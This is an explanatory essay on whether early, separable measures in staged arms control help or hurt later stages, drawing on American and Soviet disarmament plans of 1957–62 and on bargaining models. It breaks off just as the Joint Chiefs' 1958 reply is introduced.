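# Sequencing in Staged Arms Control: Do Separable Early Measures Undermine Later Stages?

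## What are stages in arms control, and when is a measure separable?

Arms control is the effort by states to agree on limits to the weapons they build, test and keep. Ambitious agreements usually take effect in stages. A stage is a set of measures that the parties carry out in one period before they begin the next set. Negotiators are tempted to put first the measures that both sides can easily accept and check.

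Two rivals considering such a plan can sign one easily checked measure now, such as a ban on nuclear tests, and keep arguing about missiles. Or they can hold that measure back until they have agreed on missiles too. Signing now secures one agreement, but waiting leaves each side with one more thing that the other wants. American and Soviet negotiators argued over versions of this choice from the late 1950s, and it has come up again in phased plans for governing advanced AI.

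A separable measure is one that the parties could agree on and carry out even if they never adopted the rest of the plan. An inseparable package is a set of measures that one side offers on condition that the other accepts all of them. Governments build packages through linkage, which means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. For example, *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy, August 11* (McCloy, 1961) describes a Soviet effort to merge the nuclear test ban talks with the talks on general disarmament. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wanted Moscow to sign the test ban without waiting for agreement on general disarmament.

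### The American plan of 1961–62

Kennedy took a staged plan to the United Nations General Assembly in September 1961. Its goal was general and complete disarmament, the reduction of national forces to what internal order and United Nations duties require. The U.S. State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961) set out three stages but gave few figures. It limited American and Soviet forces to 2.1 million men each, but for most weapons it specified only cuts to "agreed levels". American delegates provided the figures in April 1962, in a treaty outline they submitted to the eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. The text is in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962).

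In Stage I, which was to last three years, the United States, the Soviet Union and other specified states would cut their major armaments by 30 percent. They would cut each type of weapon, from heavy bombers and long-range missiles to tanks, artillery and warships, by 10 percent of the original stock each year. In the first part of the year, they would move the weapons to be cut into depots under international supervision. In the second part, they would destroy the weapons or convert them to peaceful uses. They could continue some production, but would have to scrap an additional old weapon for every new one.

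The same stage included the cut-off, an end to producing fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) for weapons. Both powers would also move an agreed quantity of the weapons-grade uranium they had already produced to non-weapons uses. The parties would stop nuclear tests if they had not already done so, keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and give notice of large military movements.

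In Stage II, also three years long, the same states would halve what remained. The state that began with 1,000 tanks would go from 700 to 350. States that joined only at this stage would cut by 65 percent to reach the same level. American and Soviet forces would also fall by half, to just over a million each. The parties would reduce their stocks of nuclear weapons, close agreed bases and set up a United Nations Peace Force. Stage III had no fixed length; the parties would complete it "as promptly as possible" within a period still to be agreed. By its end, states would hold no nuclear weapons and only the arms and men they needed for internal order, while the Peace Force would have grown until no state could challenge it.

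All of this depended on verification, which means checking that parties do what they have promised. The outline called for two different kinds. The first, verifying the destruction of declared weapons, is fairly simple because inspectors can stand at the depot and count. The second, verifying retained forces, means checking what the state still has. Suppose a government declares 1,000 missiles and inspectors see it destroy 300. If it originally owned 1,200, it now has 900 instead of 700, and the inspectors at the depot cannot detect the extra 200.

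The American answer was a form of sampling. Each state would divide its territory into zones and declare the total forces in each, without revealing exactly where they were. It would have to disclose the exact locations in a zone only after the other side chose that zone for inspection. Inspectors would then search the zone by air and on the ground, while other arrangements guarded against anyone moving weapons in or out. Inspected zones would stay open to inspection as disarmament went on and more zones were added, and inspectors would have covered the whole country by the end of Stage III. The drafters offered the zones as one example of a broader rule that the amount of inspection at any time should match the amount of disarmament under way and the risk that a violation would pose.

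Transition conditions set out what the parties had to do or verify before the next stage could begin. Stage II could start only when the parties had carried out every Stage I undertaking, all preparations for Stage II were complete, and all militarily significant states had joined. The last condition was hard to meet in 1962 because the People's Republic of China had no seat at the Geneva conference.

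In the April text, a Control Council, the governing board of a new International Disarmament Organization, would review whether the conditions were met during the last three months of the stage. If a permanent member objected, the stage could be extended by up to three months, after which the question went to the Security Council. In August the American delegation changed this procedure. The amendment, which Stevenson (1962) sent to the United Nations in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, required approval by two-thirds of the Control Council, including both the United States and the Soviet Union. Either power could therefore stop the process at the end of any stage and keep what it had gained so far. Much of the importance of Stage I's contents comes from this possibility, because a party had to be willing to accept Stage I as the final result.

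### The Soviet draft and the agreed principles

The USSR had submitted its own draft treaty to the same conference on 15 March 1962 and amended it in July and September. This draft also had three stages and an International Disarmament Organization, but it differed in speed and, more seriously, in the order of its measures.

| | American outline, April 1962 | Soviet draft treaty, March 1962, as amended that year |
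|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years, three years, then an agreed period | Four years in all, later five |
| Nuclear delivery vehicles in Stage I | Cut by 30 percent | Eliminated; from September, a few missiles kept until the end of Stage II |
| Other major arms in Stage I | Cut by 30 percent | Those of disbanded units destroyed; from July, a 30 percent cut |
| Forces of each power after Stage I | 2.1 million in uniform | 1.7 million, later 1.9 million, counting civilian employees |
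| Foreign bases | Some bases, at home or abroad, from Stage II | All closed in Stage I |
| Cut-off | Stage I | Stage II |
| Nuclear weapons | Reduced in Stage II, eliminated in Stage III | Eliminated in Stage II |
| Retained forces | Zones sampled from Stage I onward | Inspectors at sites of destruction and disbandment; access to any point after armed forces are gone |

The American plan cut everything by the same fraction, which would keep the ratio between the two arsenals roughly constant. The Soviet plan began by eliminating foreign bases and all strategic delivery vehicles, the long-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. American officials thought these vehicles were the category of weapon that mattered most to the West, so the Soviet plan seemed unfair to them.

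Yet both governments were working from the same short list of principles, which McCloy and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, had negotiated between June and September 1961. Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent it to the General Assembly as the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, usually known as the McCloy–Zorin statement. Its rule on balance is that no state or group of states may gain a military advantage at any stage, and that security must be equal for all. Each government copied that rule almost word for word into its own plan. The rule includes no way to measure advantage, which is probably why both could accept it.

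The rule on control requires strict international supervision throughout, by inspectors who can go wherever effective verification requires and whom no state can veto. How much they inspect depends on the measures in each stage. The American draft had gone further, with a sentence on verifying retained forces. Zorin accepted everything except that sentence. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State*, McCloy and Dean advised Kennedy to drop it, because refusing at that point would look like a search for a pretext. They proposed to state the American position in a letter to Zorin and repeat it in the American plan. The two powers thus agreed on strict control but left open whether inspectors could count the weapons that a state kept.

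The statement also covers early measures, and its wording on them settled a dispute from the previous summer. McCloy's opening text, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, said the purpose of negotiation was to reach the "widest possible area of agreement" on measures leading to disarmament. Zorin thought this was too vague. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, he feared that the Americans wanted to shift attention from general disarmament to isolated measures that would bring control over armaments. He also asked why, if Washington could accept time limits for particular measures, it could not add them up and set a limit for the whole programme.

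The final text is a compromise between the two sides. It allows governments to pursue early agreement on individual measures, provided that doing so does not prejudice progress on the whole programme and that the measures "facilitate and form part of that programme". The principle does not settle whether a particular early measure makes the rest easier, which is a question of fact.

### Separable, easy to verify, militarily minor

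People often treat these three properties as one, which is understandable because some proposals have all three. In November 1962, William Foster made such a proposal. His *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Foster, 1962) suggested that each power fly 30 medium jet bombers a month to depots in neutral countries, where an international group would confirm their destruction, for a total of 720 aircraft from each side over two years. The scheme was separable because it needed no disarmament treaty. It was verifiable because observers could count aircraft on an airfield. The United States was already retiring its medium bombers, so it would have given up little military strength.

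Other measures in the same plans have only one of the three properties. The cut-off is separable, since Foster was ready to see it carried out, along with a transfer of uranium, separately from Stage I. But it is not minor, because it caps the material a state can use to make bombs. It is also not easy to verify, because inspectors must watch every declared plant and give some assurance that no undeclared plant exists.

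Closing foreign bases is the reverse case. A large base on another country's soil is hard to hide and its closure is easy to confirm, but closing all its foreign bases would have been a very large military change for the United States in 1962. The measure was not separable in the Soviet draft either, because states had to dismantle their bases at the same time as they destroyed their delivery vehicles. The Soviet government had chosen to link the two, since its earlier disarmament programme listed the abolition of foreign bases among the partial measures it would accept alone. Some measures are inseparable by nature, but others are inseparable only because a government has made them conditional on something else, and a government can remove that condition.

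Cuts in military spending were only a minor measure. Foster wanted the percentages to reflect the disarmament already under way, not to put pressure on it. The cuts would therefore have removed no weapons beyond those removed by other measures, and without those measures there would have been no percentages to calculate. They were also awkward to check, because inspectors would have needed price and expenditure data from both economies. Foster recommended careful study inside the government before anyone proposed even a committee of experts.

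A measure is separable if it can stand alone, regardless of whether it matters or can be verified. An argument for signing a measure early because it is "easy" may rest on any of these three properties.

### How stages depend on one another

A separable measure can still affect later stages. Stages are interdependent when the safety, value or acceptability of one depends on what the parties do in another. This interdependence takes three forms, and the plans of 1961–62 contain clear cases of each.

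Military interdependence exists when one cut is safe only alongside another. The Defense Department made this argument in August 1961 when, as McCloy reported to Kennedy, it recommended linking cuts in delivery vehicles to simultaneous cuts in troops and conventional arms. This was the one point on which the departments had not agreed. The memorandum leaves the reasoning to its attachments, but the concern was probably that the Soviet Union had more tanks and artillery. If the United States gave up missiles and bombers while those stayed in place, it would end the stage weaker than it began, even if the Soviet Union gave up missiles too.

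Measures are interdependent in bargaining when a party grants one concession in exchange for another. By late 1962 the Soviet government had accepted 30 percent cuts for many categories but still wanted much larger ones in strategic delivery vehicles. Foster advised that the United States should not consider even a modest difference in percentages until it knew whether Moscow would take the larger cut where Moscow was ahead, in intermediate-range missiles, tanks and artillery. Kennedy approved this only as a way of exploring whether the Soviets would bargain. The cuts were linked as bargaining leverage, though missile cuts did not physically depend on tank cuts. A party has this leverage while it can still grant or withhold a concession to obtain a later one, and loses it by granting the concession without return.

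The third form is institutional, where one stage builds the inspectorate that the next one needs. Under the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's outline, the International Disarmament Organization would be established on the day the treaty took effect and start with depots, declared factories and a limited number of zones. During Stage I the parties would work out how to reduce nuclear stockpiles, because they had no agreed method yet. In the last six months of Stage II they would register and number every remaining nuclear weapon to give Stage III inspectors a list to check against. Each task depends on the one before it. An early measure helps in this way only if its inspectors learn something that the later stages require. Counting bombers at a neutral airfield would have given inspectors practice in confirming destruction, but very little in searching a zone for undeclared missiles.

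## How can an early agreement hurt or help a later one?

An early agreement changes the conditions under which the parties negotiate the next one. It can hurt if one side already has what it wanted and sees no reason to go on, or help if inspectors are already at work and the next measure therefore looks less risky. Critics of separable measures usually cite one or more of five harms: the early measure may use up bargaining leverage, leave one side dangerously weak between stages, reassure people too soon, bind one side more tightly than the other, or shift the competition to weapons that remain uncontrolled. Defenders have an answer to each, and a small numerical example helps show when they are right.

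### An invented example with two measures

Two states, East and West, are considering two measures. East wants Measure A, which closes some foreign bases under international inspection, and West mildly dislikes it. West wants Measure B, which lets inspectors search for weapons that states have kept, and East dislikes it. The invented numbers below show how much better or worse off each government expects to be.

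| | Value to East | Value to West | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +3 | −1 | West refuses |
| B alone | −2 | +4 | East refuses |
| A and B together | +1 | +3 | Both accept |
| B, once A is in force | −2 | +4 | East refuses |
| B, once A's inspectors have raised its value to East by 3 | +1 | +4 | Both accept |

Suppose allies or voters press West into granting A first. East now has its 3 points. Accepting B would reduce that to 1, so East refuses, and West is left at −1. B is as valuable as before, but West has already given away A, which it could have traded for B.

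East gets 3 points from A alone and 1 from the package, while West does better with the package. East will therefore tend to praise early separate agreements and West will tend to insist on linkage, even if both would welcome the full plan. A government's view of separable measures may reflect its attitude to disarmament less than it reflects which measure would be separated.

In the last row of the table, only East's view of B changes. East at first dislikes B because it fears that inspectors will pass what they see to West's military planners. After A's inspectors spend several years at the closed bases without leaking anything, East values B 3 points more, so B passes on its own. East ends with 4 points and West with 3, so East does better than under the original package and West does no worse.

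Once an early measure is in place, a later one can pass without any further trade only if every party whose consent is needed gains from it. Let *b* be what the later measure was worth to a party at the outset, and *s* the change that the early measure makes to that value. The later measure passes if *b* + *s* is greater than zero for each of these parties. East started with *b* = −2, so the inspectors had to raise B's value to East by more than 2. The change can also be negative. If closing the bases left West so exposed that B became worth 5 points less to it, West would reject the measure it had originally wanted.

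Granting A early therefore does not harm bargaining over B if both sides already want B, because leverage is needed only for measures that someone would otherwise refuse.

West also has to consider that East may never accept the package. Let *q* be the chance that East accepts it if West holds out, and *p* the chance that B follows if West grants A first. Ignoring delay, holding out is worth 3*q* to West and going first is worth 4*p* − 1. If the package has a 20 percent chance, West should go first as long as it thinks B has more than a 40 percent chance of following. If the package has an 80 percent chance, B would need more than an 85 percent chance. Two officials who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about splitting the measures if they disagree about how likely East is to accept the package.

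### Spending bargaining leverage

West's problem in the example is common to every exchange in which one party performs first. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* (1998) describes how the first mover risks exploitation and has to trust the other side. In the late 1950s, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly warned that Moscow might accept the parts of a plan that suited it and leave the rest.

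Linkage is the usual protection. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known proposals for linkage seemed to come from countries that had a dominant position on one issue and hoped to use it on others. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they considered how linkage could also help countries complete more agreements from which both sides gain. In the example, East gives up A to get B, because governments rarely pay one another cash for military concessions. The trade is possible because each side gives up something that it values less than the other does.

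A larger package can be harder to agree on. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) shows that adding an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or eliminate that zone, or give one side more power over the other. Suppose West adds a measure C to the package, worth −4 to East and +1 to West. The three measures together are worth −3 to East, so East would reject the full package but accept the other two measures if C were split off.

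The same arithmetic can be used to answer the complaint about leverage. After granting A, West can look for another measure that East wants. If a measure D is worth +3 to East and −1 to West, then B and D together give East 1 point and West 3, the same as the original package. West has lost one bargaining chip, which is serious only if it has no others. If East would never accept B, whatever West could offer in return, then West gains nothing in the negotiation by withholding A, and both sides lose whatever good A would have done.

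In arms control these theories have two weaknesses. First, a delegation has to know roughly what each measure is worth to the other side, which has an incentive to exaggerate its losses. Sebenius lists complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and transaction costs among the things that can upset this calculation, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, also point to the added transaction costs. Second, the simple version of these theories treats each government as one person with one set of values. The American departments that prepared the 1961 plan could not agree on whether missile cuts had to wait for troop cuts.

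The other, more basic weakness is that linkage theory is mainly about getting consent, but states still have to carry out a package over time. East and West may sign A and B on the same day, with A due in the first year and B in the fourth. East can then benefit from A for three years and find a reason not to carry out B. Under the American outline as amended in August 1962, either power could block the move to the next stage, so even a single treaty covering all three stages would not have guaranteed reaching the second. A package protects West's leverage after the signing only if its measures take effect in parallel, or if West still has something to withhold when B is due.

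### A dangerous imbalance between stages

A plan may be fair at its beginning and its end but leave one side exposed in the middle. The Defense Department had this concern in 1961 about cutting missiles and bombers before conventional arms. The exposure is worse if it also affects the next round of talks, because a weakened state may have to accept poorer terms, which weaken it further.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analysed this problem for territory. Two states divide land, and both know each state's strength and how much war would harm it. In every period, State 1 proposes a division, and State 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states, and the winner takes all the land. A state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, so conceding land now makes the next demand harder to resist.

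In the model, State 2 gives up land without fighting, provided that a small loss of land causes only a small loss of military strength. State 1 uses salami tactics. In each period it asks for just enough land to leave State 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting, so no single demand is worth a war.

Whether the slicing ever stops depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. In the simplest case, a state's chance of victory equals its share of the land. State 1's share then grows each period by *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *c* is the cost of war to State 2 and *δ* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives the next period relative to the present one. If war costs State 2 half of what the whole territory yields in one period and *δ* is 0.9, State 1 gains half a percent of the territory each period. Starting from equal shares, State 2 loses its last land after 100 periods,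 without a war being fought.

If land affects the odds only half as strongly and the other numbers stay the same, the concessions slow down and the division settles near 60 percent for State 1. Fearon calls this defence dominance, because a smaller state can still defend itself fairly well. Under offence dominance, where small changes in land cause large changes in the odds, the state that starts ahead ends up with nearly everything.

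War breaks out in the model when a concession would cause a sudden jump in power. Suppose State 1 is already dissatisfied enough to fight, and the next slice includes a mountain pass that protects State 2's capital. State 1 might promise to take the pass and ask for nothing more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise afterwards. State 2 knows this and may prefer to fight at once. Fearon found a similar problem when concessions come only in lumps of a fixed size. States that care enough about the future will then refuse even a small lump, so either nothing changes or there is a war. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism explains preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks.

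A staged plan should therefore avoid steps that shift the balance of power a long way at once. The American outline's yearly cuts of 10 percent in each type of weapon fit this advice. The original Soviet draft looks much more like a step to avoid, because it eliminated every nuclear delivery vehicle in Stage I while large conventional armies remained.

The comparison with land is limited, though, because a destroyed missile, unlike lost territory, does not pass to the rival, and both states may be safer with fewer missiles. States in Fearon's model also know each other's strength exactly, which disarming states do not. Much of the danger between stages comes from weapons that one side may have hidden, so an imbalance that looks modest in the declared numbers could actually be large.

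Defenders of early measures can answer that the right one narrows the gap. A state whose growing strength alarms its rival can stop the weapons programme behind that growth, or pull its troops back from the border. Either step is more convincing than a promise of good behaviour, because undoing it would take time and the rival would probably notice. The complaint about imbalance is therefore a reason to reject particular measures, not all of them. Foster's scheme for scrapping equal numbers of medium bombers, for example, would have left neither side exposed.

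### False reassurance

An agreement that is easy to keep may persuade a government, or its voters, that the danger has passed. Public pressure for harder measures then fades, and inspections become hard to fund. In the example, the early measure lowers the value people place on B. A rival might even plan for this, keeping its small promises to win trust for a large one it intends to break.

But small agreements can also give governments information they have few other ways of getting. By 1960 the American economist Thomas Schelling had made the case for dividing a bargain into pieces. He imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays first can be cheated. If they take turns paying $10,000 at a time, neither has more than one payment at risk. Until the last few payments, they also have a good reason to continue, because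 cheating would save $10,000 but lose the rest of the deal.

In Schelling's story, both people know what the other wants. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Only one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither partner can improve on alone, meets Watson's strong condition on renegotiation, and in it the partners begin with low stakes. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, has an even more hopeful result for rivals, which is that two trustworthy partners can build cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

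Watson gave arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples when he described the research project. If two countries carried out a huge agreement quickly and one cheated, the result would be disastrous for the country that kept it. Starting small means that a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake, so the early measure works as a test.

An experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), reported in *Starting Small*, gives some support for starting small. People played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In one condition the players decided how to divide the stakes between the rounds. They learned that they did better by putting less into the first round, and they gained more from doing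 so than players did when the experimenters imposed the same division. One possible explanation is that choosing a small first round shows a wish to reach the second. If so, East will learn less about West's intentions from a measure that West adopts under pressure than from one that West proposes freely. However, a two-round laboratory game is very different from a disarmament treaty.

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought one side could begin without any agreement. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats frighten the other into making its own, and in 1962 he proposed reversing it through graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains, one side announces small conciliatory moves in advance and carries them out on its own, then makes bigger ones if the other side reciprocates. Osgood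 wanted the moves to be of different kinds, and the risk in each to depend on how well the rival had responded so far.

In GRIT, Osgood argues that a unilateral concession can be more persuasive than a trade, because the rival can see that nobody forced it. This challenges the complaint that conceding something for nothing wastes leverage. His argument depends on the rival being mainly afraid, since an ambitious rival can accept each concession and wait for the next. Osgood would limit the loss by no longer enlarging the concessions when the rival doesn't respond. But a concession small enough to be safe with an ambitious rival may also be too small to persuade a frightened one.

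Good conduct in one field of arms control may be weak evidence of good conduct in another, which is a further problem with starting small. A state that means to hide missiles has every reason to observe a ban on nuclear tests, so years of perfect compliance would be no evidence about the missiles. Watson's argument also depends on the partner discovering the betrayal. If a small measure has weak inspection, a state may cheat unnoticed and appear trustworthy. An early measure is most informative when violations are visible and the task resembles what comes later. By that standard, a trial inspection of one zone for retained weapons would be a better test than the destruction of old bombers, although it would be harder to negotiate.

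### A step that one side can reverse more easily

Suppose the United States closes an overseas base while the Soviet Union moves an army a few hundred miles back inside its own territory. If the talks then collapse, the army can return by rail. The United States would have to persuade a foreign government to let it come back and then rebuild what it had dismantled, so only the Soviet Union can credibly threaten to withdraw its concession.

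Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, examined the simpler case in which neither side can reduce its cooperation. In every period, two players each choose whether to raise their level of cooperation or keep it the same. Each would prefer not to raise its own level but benefits when the other does. Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, because complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild once destroyed.

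When cooperation is irreversible, a player cannot punish cheating by returning to its old behaviour. It can only refuse to go further, so there must always be a further step to refuse. If the players knew that a certain step was the last, each would skip it, since the other would have nothing left to withhold. Threatening to withhold that step would then deter no one, so each would skip the step before it too, and so on back to the first. Cooperation can therefore last only if it keeps increasing, with no final step. Lockwood and Thomas credit Schelling with perhaps the first statement of the basic idea.

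They illustrate the result with an example in which each player's payoff is the other's level minus half the square of its own. The best level for both is 1. With *δ* at 0.8, the most cooperative path the players can sustain starts at 0.4 and climbs towards 0.8. In their equation, each new level is the square of the previous one, divided by 1.6, plus 0.4, so the second level is 0.5, the third about 0.56 and the tenth only 0.69.

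The players never reach the best level, 1, because near it one more step by both brings each of them almost no net gain, while a player that skips its own step still avoids the whole loss from taking it. More patient players get further, and in this example the limit always equals *δ*. If the loss and gain from each step stay constant up to the best level, sufficiently patient players can come as close to full cooperation as they like, while less patient players get no cooperation at all. The threshold is a *δ* of 0.5 when a player loses half as much from its own step as it gains from the other's.

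This extends the leverage argument to compliance after the treaty is signed. The prospect of later stages gives the parties a reason to comply with earlier ones only if they still want what the later stages offer. If Stage I delivers most of the benefit, the threat to cancel Stage II will not deter violations. General disarmament has a further problem at the final stage, because there would be no Stage IV to withhold. Something else would have to enforce that stage, presumably the United Nations Peace Force in the American outline.

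The punishment in the model is also severe, since both players stop for good after a single missed step. Real governments may be unwilling to abandon a treaty over five undeclared tanks. *Escalating games* (Dubovik and Parakhonyak, 2018) examines players who cannot answer small violations with large punishments, perhaps because the public would think it unreasonable. It shows that, under this limit, adding enough intermediate levels of cooperation to any prisoner's dilemma can make full conflict the only equilibrium, however patient the players are. Schelling was more optimistic about small penalties, which he thought a rival would find easier to believe than one enormous threat. Dividing a plan into many steps reduces what each side risks at any moment, but it may also produce many violations that seem too small to punish.

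Irreversibility also has an advantage, because a state that has destroyed a weapon cannot quickly get it back. Lockwood and Thomas point out that this rules out one way of cheating. An irreversible early measure therefore keeps its value even if the later talks fail. But irreversibility also weakens punishment, and in an extension of the model, Lockwood and Thomas found that a little reversibility can help. Letting players lower their cooperation by a small percentage makes cheating more tempting and punishment harsher, and the effect on punishment is stronger.

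Negotiators can apply this by pairing steps that would take each side about the same time and money to undo. They can also require weapons to go into supervised storage before being destroyed, as in the American outline. Stored weapons are out of use, but their owner could take them back if the other side stopped cooperating.

Lockwood and Thomas's model does not cover the case of the base and the army because its two players are identical, a limit they acknowledge. They also assume that each player sees everything the other has done, which for arms would require complete verification of retained forces. If only one side can reverse its step, the model's reasoning suggests that this side has both the greater temptation to cheat and the stronger means of punishing the other. The side that cannot reverse its step has reason to ask for something extra in return, or for the other to go first.

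### Competition moves to what is still uncontrolled

A limit on one weapon frees money, engineers and factories for others. Lockwood and Thomas's model leaves out this problem and a similar one they describe in business. Firms in a declining industry may cut their capacity, but each still decides how much to produce with what remains. A state that scraps 300 missiles can likewise improve the 700 it keeps. The American outline allowed some production in Stage I, which left room for such improvements.

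The shift can make a later agreement harder to reach, because officers, laboratories and companies soon depend on the new programme. In the invented example, East might respond to A by building mobile missiles. B's inspectors would find them, so B's value to East falls from −2 to −4. The good record of A's inspectors still adds 3, but the total is −1 and East refuses. An early measure can therefore improve trust and still leave the next one out of reach.

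States look for new weapons whether or not a treaty limits the old ones, so the competition might have moved even without the early measure. The fair comparison is with what states would have built without it. States also tend to spend first on the weapons from which they expect the greatest advantage. If a treaty rules those out, some of the effort will move to a second choice, which should usually have less military value.

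This reply is weaker when the substitute is harder to inspect or more dangerous in a crisis. For example, inspectors can count missiles in fixed silos far more easily than missiles on trucks, though the two may be equally useful to their owner. An early measure that encourages such a switch could leave both sides worse off even if neither gained an advantage.

Rivals may also come to want limits on the new weapon once both are paying for it, in which case the early measure has helped create demand for a later one. This is less likely if one side is well ahead. Negotiators can prepare for either outcome by requiring states to report what they build in the neighbouring field, even if they cannot yet agree to limit it. A reporting duty is easier to accept than a ban and would give later negotiators a starting figure, though inspectors would still need to check it.

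## Why did the Joint Chiefs reject separate disarmament measures in 1957 and 1958?

On 29 August 1957, four years before Kennedy's staged plan, the United States, Britain, France and Canada made a disarmament offer that they refused to split up. They presented it to the Soviet Union in a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission. In December Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, asked the US government to offer some of the measures separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, objected. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1957) circulated Stassen's report to the National Security Council with the August paper attached.

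### The package of August 1957

The four governments proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each cut their forces to 2.5 million men within a year, and Britain and France to 750,000 each. Each country would also put agreed quantities of weapons into supervised depots on its own territory. Talks on lower ceilings for the great powers, 2.1 million and then 1.7 million, would begin once the parties were satisfied that everyone had complied, other essential states had joined, and there had been progress on "political issues", which probably meant Germany above all. Earlier that year, Stassen (1957) had given the same three ceilings to Valerian Zorin, then the Soviet delegate, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*.

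The package also tied the nuclear test halt to the cut-off. Tests would stop for twelve months, provided that the parties had agreed on inspection posts. They would stop for another twelve if the posts were working and preparations for inspecting the cut-off were going well. After 24 months, any party could test again if the cut-off was not in force. The cut-off itself would begin one month after an international board certified that its inspection system was ready. The State Department's June paper, *US Position on First Phase of Disarmament*, had projected a test halt in July 1958 and a cut-off in July 1959 or later. So even within the package, Moscow would probably have received the test halt it wanted about a year before Washington received the cut-off it wanted.

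To guard against surprise attack, the West proposed opening all of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union to air and ground inspection. If the Soviet Union refused, the West would accept a smaller zone around the Arctic. Europe as far east as the Urals would also be open to inspection, but only if the Soviet Union accepted one of the other two zones.

Section XI, the last, made the whole paper an inseparable package. The four governments offered it "on the understanding that its provisions are inseparable".

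The Soviet Union rejected it. The evidence here for its reasons comes mainly from American officials. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, wrote in September that the Soviet leaders thought the terms heavily favoured the West. He believed that they wanted a first agreement, and that offering them this one was not a fair test of whether they did. Stassen later told the Council that the European zone must have looked unfair to them. Soviet negotiators had been no more generous in April, when they offered a zone that covered 32 percent of their own territory, in a less developed region, and 77 percent of the United States, including nuclear testing sites and many large air bases.

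Under Section XI of the package, Moscow also could not have a nuclear test halt, which it had pursued for two years, without a cut-off in nuclear weapons production, which it was in no hurry to adopt. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, note that the Soviet plan of May 1955 contained the first proposal by a great power for a nuclear test ban. On 7 June 1957 Soviet negotiators accepted inspection stations on their own soil to monitor a test halt and suggested that it last two or three years. Their plan of March 1957 left the production cut-off to a second stage, and they had not responded to an American proposal for an earlier date.

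The Joint Chiefs may also have had an older objection. In 1955, according to Clemens and Griffiths, the Soviet Union wanted each stage to follow the last on a fixed schedule, while the West wanted the move to the next stage to depend on a report from the control organisation. Many of the later steps in the August paper required every party, including each Western one, to declare itself satisfied.

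### Stassen's plan to separate the measures

Stassen wanted to begin with the measures he thought Moscow might accept and leave the rest for later. All signatories would promise "an early and sustained effort" during the test halt to agree on further steps, including everything else in the August paper.

| | Western package, August 1957 | Stassen's plan, December 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Stop for 12 months, and for 12 more if the cut-off is on its way | Stop for 24 months |
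| Monitoring stations | Number left to experts | Eight to twelve in the USSR, as many in the United States, others elsewhere |
| Cut-off | One month after its inspectors are ready | Later negotiation |
| Force ceilings | 2.5 million each for the two great powers; lower figures later | Later negotiation |
| Inspection zone in Europe | As far as the Urals, if Moscow accepts another zone | From just east of Paris to about the longitude of Minsk |
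| Inspection zone elsewhere | All of the USSR, the United States and Canada, or an Arctic zone | Eastern Siberia and the Soviet Arctic, matched by Western territory of similar area |
| Relation between measures | Inseparable | Separable, with a promise to negotiate the rest |

He also wanted a committee to study how inspectors could keep outer space peaceful, and a permanent United Nations organisation to supervise whatever the parties agreed.

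Some of Stassen's reasons were political. Friendly governments as well as Soviet allies had criticised the inseparability clause at the General Assembly. In November the United States had helped defeat an Indian resolution there for an inspected test halt, by 34 votes to 24 with 20 abstentions. Only four Asian countries and no African ones had voted with the United States. Stassen thought that Asia and Africa might decide the contest with the Soviet bloc, and the leaders of India and Japan were asking for a separate test halt.

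He also argued that only an actual offer could show whether Moscow would accept a reasonable agreement with inspections. If Thompson was right about how Moscow viewed the August terms, repeating them would not answer that question.

He thought a halt in testing would do the United States little harm. Negotiation and ratification would take until at least September 1958, by which time the next American test series would be over. Leading scientists had said that they could keep their laboratories together for two years without test explosions. A halt would slow the development of new weapons while the United States was ahead, and it would discourage other countries from making their own. If the Soviet Union violated the agreement in any important way, the United States could end the halt early.

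Stassen also expected the early measures to make later ones easier. A halt would create a United Nations inspectorate with stations inside the Soviet Union, and the inspectorate might later supervise cuts in weapons and troops. He was counting on this institutional interdependence, but he did not make American security depend on it. One of his stated objectives was that a first agreement should do no harm if wider disarmament never followed.

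His plan did keep some leverage, because the halt would expire after 24 months. If Moscow had let the other talks stall, Washington could have refused to renew the halt. But the promise to negotiate was weak, since a government could keep it just by attending meetings.

### The Chiefs' reply

Lay sent the Council the answer on 3 January 1958. His second *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* circulated a paper signed by General Nathan Twining, the Chiefs' chairman.

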